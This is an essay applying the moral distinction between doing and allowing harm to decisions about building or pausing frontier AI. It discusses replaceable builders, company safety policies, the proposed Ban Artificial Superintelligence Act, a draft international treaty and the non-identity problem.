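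In Technology 2 you also know exactly how many other people will take part, which nobody deciding whether to work on AI knows. Suppose you knew only that the number of other users was equally likely to be any number in a range of 25,000. You would have a one in 25,000 chance of being the user who takes the total to the next threshold and gives another 1,000 people cancer. The expected harm is 0.04 cancers, the same as your share if 25,000 users split the blame for 1,000 cases equally. People who say that their own contribution makes no difference are usually in this position, where it probably makes none but has a small chance of making a very large one.

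### Making a difference and contributing causally

Unruh thinks that conduct can count as harming either because it makes someone suffer a harm they would otherwise have escaped or because it contributes causally to a harm. Either is enough to give us a reason against the conduct. The two usually occur together, but a replaceable builder can contribute causally to a harm that would have happened anyway.

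| | Contributes causally | Does not contribute causally |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes a difference** | A company builds a fatal system that nobody else would have built. | A company says nothing about a fatal flaw in a rival's system, though a warning would have stopped the rival. |
| **Makes no difference** | A company builds a fatal system that a rival would otherwise have built. | A company says nothing about the flaw, and the rival would have ignored a warning. |

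Unruh uses a case of Woollard's called Shooting Match to show that causal contribution matters. Barney is about to shoot Victor, and nobody can stop him. Adam, who wants to kill Victor himself, shoots first. Victor is no worse off than if Adam had not shot, but Adam has clearly harmed him.

Unruh then adds a bystander, Claire, who could stop Adam but not Barney and does nothing. Claire could not have prevented Victor's death, so Unruh denies that she allowed it. The fact that Victor would have died anyway therefore excuses Claire but not Adam, the gunman. By the same reasoning, an official who could have stopped one laboratory but not its equally dangerous rival has not allowed the catastrophe, but the laboratory that caused it has done harm.

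The strength of the reason against a replaceable builder is harder to judge. Woollard argues that harming people is much easier to justify if it does not leave them worse off. For example, killing one person as a side effect of saving another seems wrong, but it seems permissible if somebody else was about to kill the first person anyway. Unruh thinks that neither way of harming is weightier in principle, and that their relative weight depends on circumstances such as what the agent would lose by holding back. She concludes that the reason against doing harm that makes nobody worse off is not necessarily stronger than the reason against allowing harm that one could have prevented. So if a builder is replaceable, critics of AI cannot assume that the harm it would do outweighs the deaths from disease that it could prevent.

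A replaceable builder may not save anyone who would otherwise die, because a rival that would build the same system anyway would also find the same cures. It would then lack the justification in Woollard's example, where the killing is permissible because it saves a life that would otherwise be lost. Its remaining reasons to build are mostly its own profit and market position. Unruh mentions Christian Barry's argument that even people who would add only slightly to an overdetermined harm can be required to bear significant inconvenience to avoid contributing. Giving up market share may be such an inconvenience.

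### How people in the field reason

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was taking a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He thinks there is a double-digit chance that technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy the entire future of the human species. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that medical and economic benefits do not currently justify it. In his view, the "only viable justifications" for a company's attempt to build superintelligence rest on the chance that others would build it regardless.

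Carlsmith believes, with some doubt, that Anthropic changes things for the better, because it is unusually likely to do things like share safety research, publicise evidence of danger and support good regulation. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he acknowledges that this exercise requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that the company may already have taken too many of the people who work on safety. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would cripple its business.

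In a footnote, Carlsmith considers whether it can be right to work for an organisation that does more harm than good. He says that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. The employee's own work might do enough good to outweigh this, but he recognises that joining could have good results and still be impermissible. He offers no full argument on that question, only a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knows at AI companies are right to work there. An intuition about people one knows and likes is weak evidence against the opposite intuition about Arms Trader.

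He also considers the idea that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every company to follow, which would be to stop. He rejects it because some competitors plan to continue whatever anyone else does. Still, he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should stop even if its competitors don't.

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after working on AI safety there for three years, sets a stricter standard in *Principles for the AGI Race*. One of his principles is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but ten times might be, if the people doing the calculation were confident that they had not made a tenfold error. He also wants independent reviewers to check their work. He ranks the possible evidence of safety from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible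 for AI, down to what he calls "vibes". When the risk is catastrophic, he considers it unacceptable to find a dangerous behaviour and merely patch it, because nobody would know how many similar problems remained.

Saunders does not rule out racing. He imagines joining the Manhattan Project as a physicist to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first, and hopes he would have resigned, as Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb and the reason for joining was gone. He therefore wants anyone in a race to write down in advance when they would stop, find out how close their rivals really are, weigh a rival's victory against the dangers of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as diplomacy. At OpenAI he saw almost no serious effort to do these things.

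Others think no evidence could be good enough. In one online argument about Anthropic, a critic held that racing to build something that could wipe out humanity is forbidden, just as murder is. The critic argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to work. An opponent replied that a person you decide not to murder normally lives, while humanity may die even if one company stops. The opponent also compared a careful builder to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. Like Bostrom's similar comparison, this leaves out the patient's consent.

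The critic allowed that a company might be harder to judge if it loudly told everyone to shut its industry down and lobbied for this. The opponent took this to mean that the two of them disagreed only about how good the reasons for building had to be. That seems too quick, because a company that asks the public to stop it gives people a chance to refuse the risk, as well as a better estimate of the consequences. However, it cannot give that chance to people not yet conceived, and the public does not consent by doing nothing.

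### What companies say about stopping alone

Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic weakened these commitments in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

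Anthropic's reason for building frontier AI is the "more careful builder" defence. Any company that believes it is safer than its competitors can use this defence, however dangerous its own system becomes, as long as somebody else's is worse.

In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some insiders want companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. In the replies Mills reports, neither company promises to stop while rivals continue.

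Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced its delay six days later. Six weeks is a short delay and one day's share price proves little, but the rise is some evidence that a company can hold back a little on its own without investors punishing it.

A company that worries about what its competitors will do has good reason to support limits that bind everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed such limits. They would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric.

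### What a more careful builder has to show

Amodei argues that whether someone can use a system to make a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. Whether people lose control of the system depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they are willing to hold it back. Even if Amodei is right, adding a careful builder to the race may not make the world safer, because its rivals may speed up in response.

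Suppose a reckless company, working alone, would build a system with a 5% risk of causing extinction. A careful company joins the race, and its system would carry a 4% risk. But the competition makes the reckless company cut corners, raising its system's risk to 6%. Assume that only the first system to be finished matters. If each company is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is still 5%, so the careful company hasn't reduced it by joining. If the careful company has an 80% chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 4.4%.

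Even that improvement might not satisfy a believer in the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. By joining, the careful company takes on a 3.2% risk of causing extinction itself (80% of 4%) to reduce the risk from its rival from 5% to 1.2%. Someone who counts harm done at least a fifth more heavily than harm allowed would tell it to stay out. The company could answer that it lowers the risk everyone faces, and that harm is easier to justify when it leaves nobody worse off. That is a good answer if the figures are right, but the company can be sure that it is adding a risk of its own, while the reduction in its rival's risk is only a forecast.

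The defence therefore needs several kinds of evidence. The company has to show that a rival really would build a comparable system, and when. As Saunders points out, a competitor may be close behind only because it has been copying the leader, in which case it might not get much further alone. The company also has to estimate how much its own research, products and publicity speed up everyone else. Outsiders should measure how much safer its systems are, because nearly every company will think itself more careful than its competitors. (Paying for safety research elsewhere is not evidence of this, and raises the separate question of whether one can offset a risk one has imposed.)

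Finally, the company needs to show that it will still be careful when care requires sacrifices. The change to Anthropic's policy counts against it here. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said that the old policy was binding. Another participant thought that people had only got the impression that it was binding, though Anthropic was responsible for giving it. On either account, people trusted the company to be more careful partly because of a commitment that it later dropped. Before the change, Carlsmith had written that companies' freedom to revise such policies limits how far anyone can rely on them.

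### The employee, the company and the state

An employee is usually easier to replace than a company and so has a weaker reason to abstain, though on Gardner's and Unruh's accounts it is still a reason. Its strength depends on the work, since an engineer who makes models more capable contributes to whatever harm they do, while a colleague who finds out how they go wrong may prevent some of it. It also matters who would take the job otherwise, and what that person would do differently. A researcher cannot consistently claim both that the company needs her influence and that anyone could have done her work. Employees are also much harder to replace as a group, since a company that can hire another engineer within months could not quickly replace half of its research staff. Saunders thinks leaving is the safest default for people who see bad decisions going uncorrected and have no way to hold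 their leaders accountable.

A company has only a few serious rivals, so its choices affect the pace of development far more than any one employee's do. The leading company has the weakest case for saying that others would do the same work, since nobody else can yet build what it is building. A trailing company can more plausibly say that it makes no difference, but then it can hardly claim that its careful example is making the whole industry safer.

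A state has less excuse than either, because it can stop some of the others who would build it anyway. If one domestic company would take another's place, a legislature can bind both. The state can still say that foreign companies would carry on, but it can negotiate with foreign governments, and Saunders points out that never trying diplomacy guarantees that it won't succeed. If the state tries and fails, it may be in Claire's position, unable to prevent the harm and so not guilty of allowing it. A state that builds frontier AI itself cannot use that excuse and needs the same evidence as a company. A state that pays companies to race cannot fully rely on the excuse either. Unruh suggests that policymakers who knowingly give companies an incentive to do harm share responsibility for the resulting harm.

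## Deciding whether a pause only allows harm

If a company pauses frontier AI development, or a state makes it pause, some people may die of diseases that AI would have cured. Defenders of a pause usually say that disease kills those people and the pause only fails to save them. This is true of some pauses but doubtful for others.

A laboratory that never builds a system differs from one that switches off a system hospitals already use. A government that forbids others to build is a further case, because it restricts what other people do. A laboratory that stops its research but leaves a dangerous system running may continue to harm people during the pause.

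### A laboratory declines to build

An AI company that declines to build a system that might have cured cancer does not start the disease or keep it going. Nearly everything its staff could do other than build the system would leave the patients just as ill. On all four accounts of doing harm, from Foot's to Woollard's, the company only allows the deaths.

How far this excuses the laboratory depends on what Unruh calls the Allowing Thesis, the part of the Doctrine that limits our duty to prevent harm. This limit is why people may go on holiday instead of giving the money to charity. A laboratory that declines to build can appeal to the same limit, so it need not prove that its pause will save more lives than its system would have.

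Only allowing harm is a weaker excuse for some agents. Unruh points out that failing to save someone is harder to justify if you are their carer or have promised to save them. A company that raises money by talking about cures has not promised one to any patient. But a government has special duties to its citizens, so it needs a better reason than a private company to turn down research that would save them, though it too would only be allowing harm.

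Laboratories that agree to slow down not only decline to build but also persuade each other to decline. They still seem only to allow harm as long as any of them is free to leave the agreement. Similarly, a lifeguard who talks a colleague out of a dangerous rescue has not physically restrained her. An agreement with penalties for leaving is closer to a ban, though.

### A laboratory withdraws help that people already have

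Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993) is about people who take away help they or others have given. In one of his cases, a Dutch boy plugs a crack in a dike with his finger. After many hours without help, he gets bored and hungry and leaves, and the dike bursts and floods the town. In another, a worker seals a cracked pipe that was leaking poison into the water supply, then comes back a year later and removes the seal. Both remove a barrier they had provided themselves, and many people die, but McMahan thinks the boy lets people die while the worker kills them.

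The boy protected the town only while he kept his finger in the dike, whereas the seal would have held without further effort from the worker. McMahan also thinks it matters whether the help had begun to work and who had provided it. If a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy drags the net away, the enemy kills the jumper, because he removes protection that someone else provided.

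A model that a company runs on its own servers is like the boy's finger, because it works only while someone keeps paying for the electricity and repairing the machines. If the company switches the model off and a hospital loses a diagnostic tool, the company allows whatever harm follows. If the hospital had its own copy and the company disabled it remotely, the company would be more like the worker who removed the seal. Abandoning a half-finished training run is simpler, since the model was not yet protecting anyone.

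McMahan's test may be too lenient on a company whose customers have come to depend on it. Suppose the hospital dismissed its radiologists because the company had promised to keep the service going. If the company then withdraws the service without warning, patients are worse off than if it had never offered it. The Dutch boy would be in a similar position if he had sent the repair crew home before he got bored. A company that wants to pause can avoid most of this problem by giving the hospital enough time to rehire its radiologists.

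### A government forbids willing builders

Suppose a swimmer sets out to save a drowning man, and a bystander holds her back until the man drowns. Although the bystander did not put the man in the water, he has behaved much worse than the people on the beach who did nothing. Opponents of a ban think a government that stops companies from developing cures is like this bystander.

On Foot's account, the bystander seems only to have allowed the death, because keeping a rescuer away is close to what she calls enabling. Foot could still condemn him, since allowing harm is sometimes appalling. If holding back a rescuer counts as allowing harm, a government gains little by showing that its ban only allows harm.

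Philosophers disagree about the closely related cases in which someone removes a barrier to a harm. Unruh records that Bennett classifies them as doing harm, Samuel Rickless classifies them as allowing harm, and McMahan thinks that some are doing and some are allowing. Matthew Hanser, whose 1999 paper discusses preventing people from being saved, and Timothy Hall both suggest that these cases belong in a third category.

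Bans seem worse than declining to help but not as bad as killing, so we might put them in a third category between doing and allowing harm. Unruh's objection to a similar proposal also applies here. Anyone who adds such a category still has to explain how much harder it is to justify harms in that category than harms we merely allow, and why. And the more cases we move into the new category, the less the original distinction explains.

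Woollard's account gives more guidance, because it counts protection that a third party provides for the victim as belonging to the victim. The swimmer was bringing help to the drowning man, so the bystander arguably did him harm by taking away something already meant for him. If the bystander had only refused to lend the swimmer his boat, he would have allowed the death. Similarly, a government that refuses to let companies use its supercomputers only withholds help, while one that forbids companies to use their own may be taking help away from patients. But no company has yet offered anyone the cures in question, and perhaps none ever will, so it is hard to see how patients could already own them. That claim would be more plausible if a cure were nearly ready.

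The swimmer also endangers nobody, unlike the driver in Rescue, who can reach five drowning people only by running over a walker. If a police officer blocks the driver's path and the five drown, the officer has prevented a rescue, as the bystander did. But the officer does not seem to have wronged the five, since nobody was entitled to save them by killing the walker.

A ban on AI is therefore much easier to justify if building AI would seriously harm other people. If it would not, the government is in the same position as the bystander on the beach. Defenders of a ban have to make the case against building AI, and cannot just say that a ban at worst allows people to die.

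Drug regulators already prevent some rescues by forbidding willing companies to sell untested medicines to willing patients, some of whom die before the trials are over. Most people accept this, even though an untested medicine mainly endangers those who choose to take it. Frontier AI would also endanger people who had refused it. However, some proposed bans on AI have no planned end, unlike drug trials.

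### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He added that a death is "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but somebody prevented the AI from existing.

The charge of murder cannot be right about a laboratory that declines to build AI. If failing to create a cure were murder, then nearly every other use of money and talent would be murder too, including any investment by Andreessen that did less for medicine than AI would. The charge is a little stronger against a company that withdraws its help, but only if the company disables systems that would have kept working without its help, or breaks a promise that patients relied on.

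Andreessen's wording fits a ban best, because he writes about AI that someone has prevented from existing. The comparison with the bystander on the beach gives him some support. But murder normally involves an intention to kill, or at least an extreme disregard for life. McMahan's enemy drags the net away because he wants the jumper dead, whereas legislators who vote for a ban are trying to keep people alive. If the danger from AI is imaginary, they may be responsible for many deaths. That would be a terrible wrong, but more like a disastrous drug regulation than murder.

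The word "any" creates a further problem for Andreessen's view. Suppose a company has a system that could end all of the 170,000 deaths that Bostrom says occur each day, and it spends an extra week testing the system. On Andreessen's view, the company would be guilty of about 1.2 million murders. Even Bostrom, who does not favour long pauses, would be recommending mass murder whenever his model favoured a short delay before deployment.

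Andreessen must also apply his standard to both building and pausing. If preventing AI from saving people is murder, building an AI system that kills them must be at least as bad. He would then have to compare the two risks, and calling one of them murder does not help him do that.

### A builder pauses but leaves its systems running

A company can announce that it has stopped training new models while its existing ones continue to do damage. If they run on its own servers, the company is still sustaining the harm and so still doing it. It is harder to classify a company that no longer controls its dangerous model, perhaps because it published the model or left it where thieves could copy it, and that does nothing when it could still warn people or help them defend themselves.

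Unruh calls this kind of failure letting oneself do harm. In her main example, taken from Jason Hanna, a woman puts poison in a teapot in the morning, knowing that her victim drinks from it every afternoon. She could still warn him. If she doesn't, she ensures that her act in the morning counts as a killing, though her silence itself does not kill him.

In one variation, the woman has time to warn her victim or to save two strangers from drowning, but not both. Most people think she should warn her victim, which suggests that letting oneself do harm is worse than merely allowing it. In another variation, two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by running over a stranger. It seems that she must not do so, even though she would be killing one person to avoid having killed two. This suggests that letting oneself do harm is less bad than doing it.

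One could reply that the silent poisoner is still in the middle of doing harm, and that she must not run over the stranger because we are especially responsible for what we do now. Unruh doubts that closeness in time explains our judgements. She imagines a woman who knows that she is going to endanger five people and then press a button that saves them by killing someone else. It seems permissible for the woman to disable the button today, even though this prevents only the later of her two harmful acts.

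Unruh concludes that letting oneself do harm is an unusual kind of allowing, worse than the ordinary kind because we have special obligations to people we have wronged by putting them in danger. Ingmar Persson suspects that it is self-indulgent to care more about one's own victims than about everybody else's. Unruh answers that we owe these obligations to the victims, much as we owe compensation to someone we have injured. She thinks the obligations remain even if the poisoner was blameless because somebody else had mislabelled the sugar jar.

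If Unruh is right, a company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model it has published should deal with that flaw before it helps with equally serious dangers it did not help create. This holds even if nobody could have foreseen the flaw. But the obligation to deal with the flaw does not permit the company to do new harm, just as the poisoner may not run over the stranger. This counts against building a still more dangerous system to control the one the company has already released.

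Pausing can also bring back a danger that the developer created earlier. Suppose a company publishes a model that helps criminals break into banks, and then runs a stronger one that protects the banks but endangers other people. Switching off the stronger model would protect those people but expose the banks again. Unruh discusses a case of Hanna's with this structure and finds that the Doctrine gives no clear verdict, because the agent lets herself do harm whichever option she chooses. The company would have done better to avoid this position, for instance by not publishing a model it could never recall.

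Unruh thinks that an institution can remain the same agent even when its staff change. A government that paid for coal-fired power stations lets itself do harm if it fails to act on climate change 50 years later, even though different people are in office. A campaign group that had no part in building the power stations only allows the harm if it fails to press the government to act. Similarly, an AI company still has its obligations after replacing its chief executive, while a regulator that had nothing to do with the model has only the ordinary duty to prevent harm.

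### What to compare a pause with

Opponents of a pause often argue about the baseline, the state of affairs against which we should judge whether someone has become worse off. A pause seems to take something away from the sick if we compare it with a future in which AI cures disease. Compared with the present, though, a pause leaves them as they are, while building adds a new danger.

Bostrom is right that neither building nor pausing is safe, but the Doctrine applies even when there is no safe option. In Rescue, the driver must stop even though neither choice is safe for everyone.

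Most accounts of doing harm also don't need this kind of baseline, because they look at how someone's conduct is connected to a death. A laboratory that declines to build is not connected to a patient's cancer, whatever we compare the patient's life with. A baseline matters more on Woollard's account, which depends on what belonged to the patient in the first place. The view that medical progress is a common inheritance, and that everyone has a claim to its results, is plausible for a vaccine that a company has already made and is hiding, but much less plausible for research that may kill other people.

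To support his view, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a risky operation and a disease that will eventually kill him. The patient might reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but he cannot wait forever. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which writers such as Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy have made, because a person who refuses to play is in no danger.

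But the distinction between doing and allowing harm still holds in Bostrom's surgical analogy. If the surgeon's knife slips and the patient dies, she has killed him, whereas if she declines to operate, the disease kills him. We let surgeons take such risks because the patient agrees to them and stands to benefit. The analogy therefore strengthens the case against waiting without showing that building and waiting are the same kind of act.

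To compare building AI to surgery, we would have to imagine a surgeon who can operate either on everyone in a town at once or on no one. If she makes a mistake, they all die. Some of them are desperately ill, others are healthy, and many have told her to leave them alone. It would be outrageous for her to go ahead just because the town's average life expectancy would rise.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström similarly complains that Bostrom's paper shows a "shockingly elitist mindset" because it does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete prohibition, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a sensible political demand, but it is not what doctors mean by informed consent, because a majority cannot consent to an operation on other people.

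Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's calculations assume. He guesses that the average person would accept less than a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people who are dying might answer differently. Even so, anyone who thinks people would be wrong to refuse the gamble needs to explain why they aren't entitled to refuse it anyway.

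A defender of Bostrom could reply that nobody asked the sick to consent to a pause either. This reply fails against a laboratory that declines to build, because a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate but not to refrain from operating. Häggström's demand for consent therefore relies on something like the distinction between doing and allowing. The reply is stronger against a ban, which stops willing surgeons from treating willing patients. But a government may surely stop the operation on the whole town, however many of the patients are willing.

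Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom evades the question of future people by leaving it for later work. Future people fit the surgical analogy badly because they are not ill yet and cannot consent. But a permanent ban would leave them with the diseases, so they are not simply bystanders at someone else's operation.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had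 written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Most of this would forbid willing builders to build. The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that more capable AI "could accelerate medical breakthroughs". This is a reason to think the Act would prevent some rescues, and so to ask whether the danger from AI is great enough to justify it, but it does not show that the Act would kill anyone.

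The pause is easier to defend than the permanent ban, since it resembles stopping the driver in Rescue while someone checks whether the path is clear. But it has no fixed end, so if a later Congress refused to fund the new department, the pause could last indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should.

The sponsors also want to hold companies to their earlier promises. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. The promises and the employees' support make it harder for the companies to object to a ban, but they don't answer the objection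 of patients, who made no such promises and whom the employees don't represent.

A more serious problem is that the bill may outlaw systems people already use. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason opposes the bill, but its argument relies on the sponsors' own description of those models.

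If that reading is correct, the Act would also take away help that people already have. A company that switches off its own service may be like the Dutch boy, but a government that orders the shutdown is more like the man who drags away somebody else's net, though without his malice. If patients died because their hospital lost a system it relied on, the government would probably have done them harm. It could avoid this by exempting medical uses or giving hospitals time to find substitutes.

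Sanders and Casar's summary of the Act, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes that the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. In this one respect, the Act does better than a simple halt to training, because companies could not leave dangerous systems running after they stopped developing new ones.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

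In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as an extreme danger. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Act, and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also restrict research into better algorithms and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. The halt could last for decades, until the parties were satisfied they could proceed safely.

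The treaty would take away less existing help than the Act might, because it lets people keep using current AI. It would also block fewer rescues than one might expect from its low threshold, since the body that runs it could make exceptions for medical technology, even above the limit. A company could still train a specialised system to find new drugs, but it could not build a general system that might cure everything.

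The treaty would block more in another way. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped. American patients might get their cures from China after a short delay, but the danger would return just as quickly. A treaty that worked would leave no other rescuer, so it would need a stronger justification than a national ban, and it would have one because it might prevent the catastrophe.

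How lenient the draft is towards existing systems depends on when governments adopt it. Scher and colleagues say the world needs to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because after that it would also have to control how people run the system. If the Anthropic and OpenAI employees in Mills's report are right about their companies' strongest internal models, a government that adopted the draft unchanged could stop new training but leave those companies running the systems that worried their staff.

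### Sorting the side effects of a ban

A ban would have side effects besides delaying cures. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would impose costs on industry, might cause secrets to leak and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Each side effect needs to be judged separately, because a government might do some of these harms and only allow others.

| Side effect | Doing or allowing? | Why |
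|---|---|---|
| People die of diseases that new AI would have cured | Disputed | The government prevents a rescue, which philosophers classify in different ways. |
| Patients lose a system that their hospital already uses | Probably doing | The government removes help that someone else provided and that was already working. |
| Researchers go to prison, and companies lose control of their chips | Doing | Officials impose these losses directly, whether or not the losses are justified. |
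| A secret project causes a catastrophe | Doing by the secret builders, allowing by governments that could have stopped them | The builders choose to break the law and start the fatal sequence. |
| A later government uses the monitoring system to persecute people | Doing by the later government | The state that created the system also lets itself do harm if it fails to add safeguards while it can. |
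| An attack on an illegal data centre kills people | Doing by the states that attack | Their weapons cause the deaths, even if the builders provoked the attack. |

A ban gives secret builders a reason to hide, but they decide for themselves to go on building, just as a rival decides for itself to speed up when the careful company enters the race. This is a reply to the objection that a ban causes secret projects by driving out honest researchers and leaving the work to reckless ones. A government that foresees secret projects should still take them into account, since it has a duty to look for the ones its ban pushes underground.

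The enforcement system is harder to excuse as only allowing harm, because governments would carry it out themselves. Under the draft treaty, they would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. The penalties for forbidden research would have to be severe enough to deter it, and the Act would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. Even if that is true, a believer in the Doctrine cannot just compare the sizes of the two risks. If a company's leaders seized power, they would be doing the harm, and a government that failed to stop them would usually only have allowed it. If the government's own inspectors abused their powers, the government itself would be doing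 harm. The government therefore has to show that its ban would reduce the total danger substantially.

The same reasoning answers another objection to a ban. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders who suspect a secret project may be tempted to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence first. If they kept to the treaty and the secret project ended in disaster, they would have allowed a catastrophe they had tried to prevent, whereas if they built first and their own system ended in disaster, they would have caused the catastrophe themselves.

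## Identifying who is harmed when each option changes who will exist

To say that a company does harm, or that a government allows it, we have to identify who is harmed. This is easy enough for people alive today but much harder for people not yet conceived, because the choice between building frontier AI and pausing also affects which of them will exist.

The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difficulty with his Risky Policy case, which Unruh quotes. A community must choose between two energy policies. Both would be safe for at least two centuries, but one would create risks for the further future. The community chooses this Risky Policy because it offers a somewhat higher standard of living for the next two hundred years. Two centuries later, a catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people. If the community had chosen the Safe Policy, none of these victims would have existed,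 because their ancestors would have led different lives and had different children.

The victims seem to have a good complaint, but under the Safe Policy they would never have existed, and other people would have lived instead. If their lives were worth living despite the catastrophe, it is hard to say how the community wronged them. This is the non-identity problem. *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases* (Johansson 2018) describes the typical case as one in which someone creates a person with low but positive well-being when they could have created a much happier person instead. There seem to be strong moral reasons against this, even though nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

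### How fast AI would replace the next generation

In Parfit's case, the population has two centuries to change. AI would change it much faster.

Around 200 million sperm compete to fertilise an egg, so a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to produce a different child. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably altered a conception once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives. If someone's drive to the shop briefly delayed a hundred other people and changed only that day for each of them, it would take 7,000 such drives to replace one child. But a change to someone's Monday also slightly changes their Tuesday, and MacAskill and Mogensen point out that an act which slightly alters the whole of one person's life will, on average, have altered a conception. If the drive does this to all hundred people, it could replace dozens of children over the following decades.

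Suppose that a billion people start using a new AI system, which lets some of them leave work earlier and keeps others up late. In a single day it affects a billion days of people's lives, enough at the same rate to alter about 1,400 conceptions. That estimate looks too low. A 70-year life lasts about 25,000 days, so if people have one child each on average, as MacAskill and Mogensen assume, a billion days include about 40,000 conceptions, and the system could alter nearly all of them.

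Before long, almost every child born to the system's users would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. The same would soon be true of other people's children, because users send those people messages, drive on the same roads and compete for the same jobs. If each user disturbed the timetable of just seven non-users, the system's effects would reach all eight billion people. This would probably take no more than a few years, except in very isolated places.

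MacAskill and Mogensen think it takes hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by one person's errand also owes their existence to it. Until then, the errand can harm or benefit many people who would have existed anyway, a point they use to defend their Paralysis Argument against the non-identity problem. Building frontier AI would leave hardly any such people. If it does damage in 2060, nearly all of the victims under the age of 30 will owe their existence to the decision to build it.

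A pause also changes who will exist, because the future population is not fixed in advance. If building AI produces one set of people and pausing produces another, each option prevents the existence of everyone who would have lived only under the other. In the earlier example, a two-year pause lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. Hardly anyone conceived after the first few years could say that the pause had lowered their own risk, because without it they would not have existed.

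Unruh doubts that real policies lead to an entirely different set of people, because a legislature that had not passed a particular law would probably have passed a similar one, not its opposite. This is a fair warning about thought experiments with only two options, but it doesn't help much here. A ban that started a month later, or exempted a few more companies, would also change when people conceive. If a difference of milliseconds changes who is conceived, two similar laws will produce different people almost as surely as two opposite ones.

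### The people affected

| Group | If companies build | If there is a pause |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | They run the risk of a catastrophe and may get new cures. | Some die of diseases that AI would have cured. |
| People who will exist either way, mostly children conceived in the first weeks or months | They run the same risk and may get the same cures. | Some lack cures they would otherwise have had. |
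| People who exist only if AI is built | They live with whatever the system does, good or bad. | They never exist. |
| People who exist only after a pause | They never exist. | They lack AI's cures for as long as the pause lasts. |
| People who never exist because of extinction | Nobody is born after the catastrophe. | Other people are born, unless a later catastrophe prevents it. |

A catastrophe could be extinction or lasting damage to the conditions in which later people live. We have to treat these separately, because lasting damage harms people in every generation, whereas after extinction there are no later people to be harmed.

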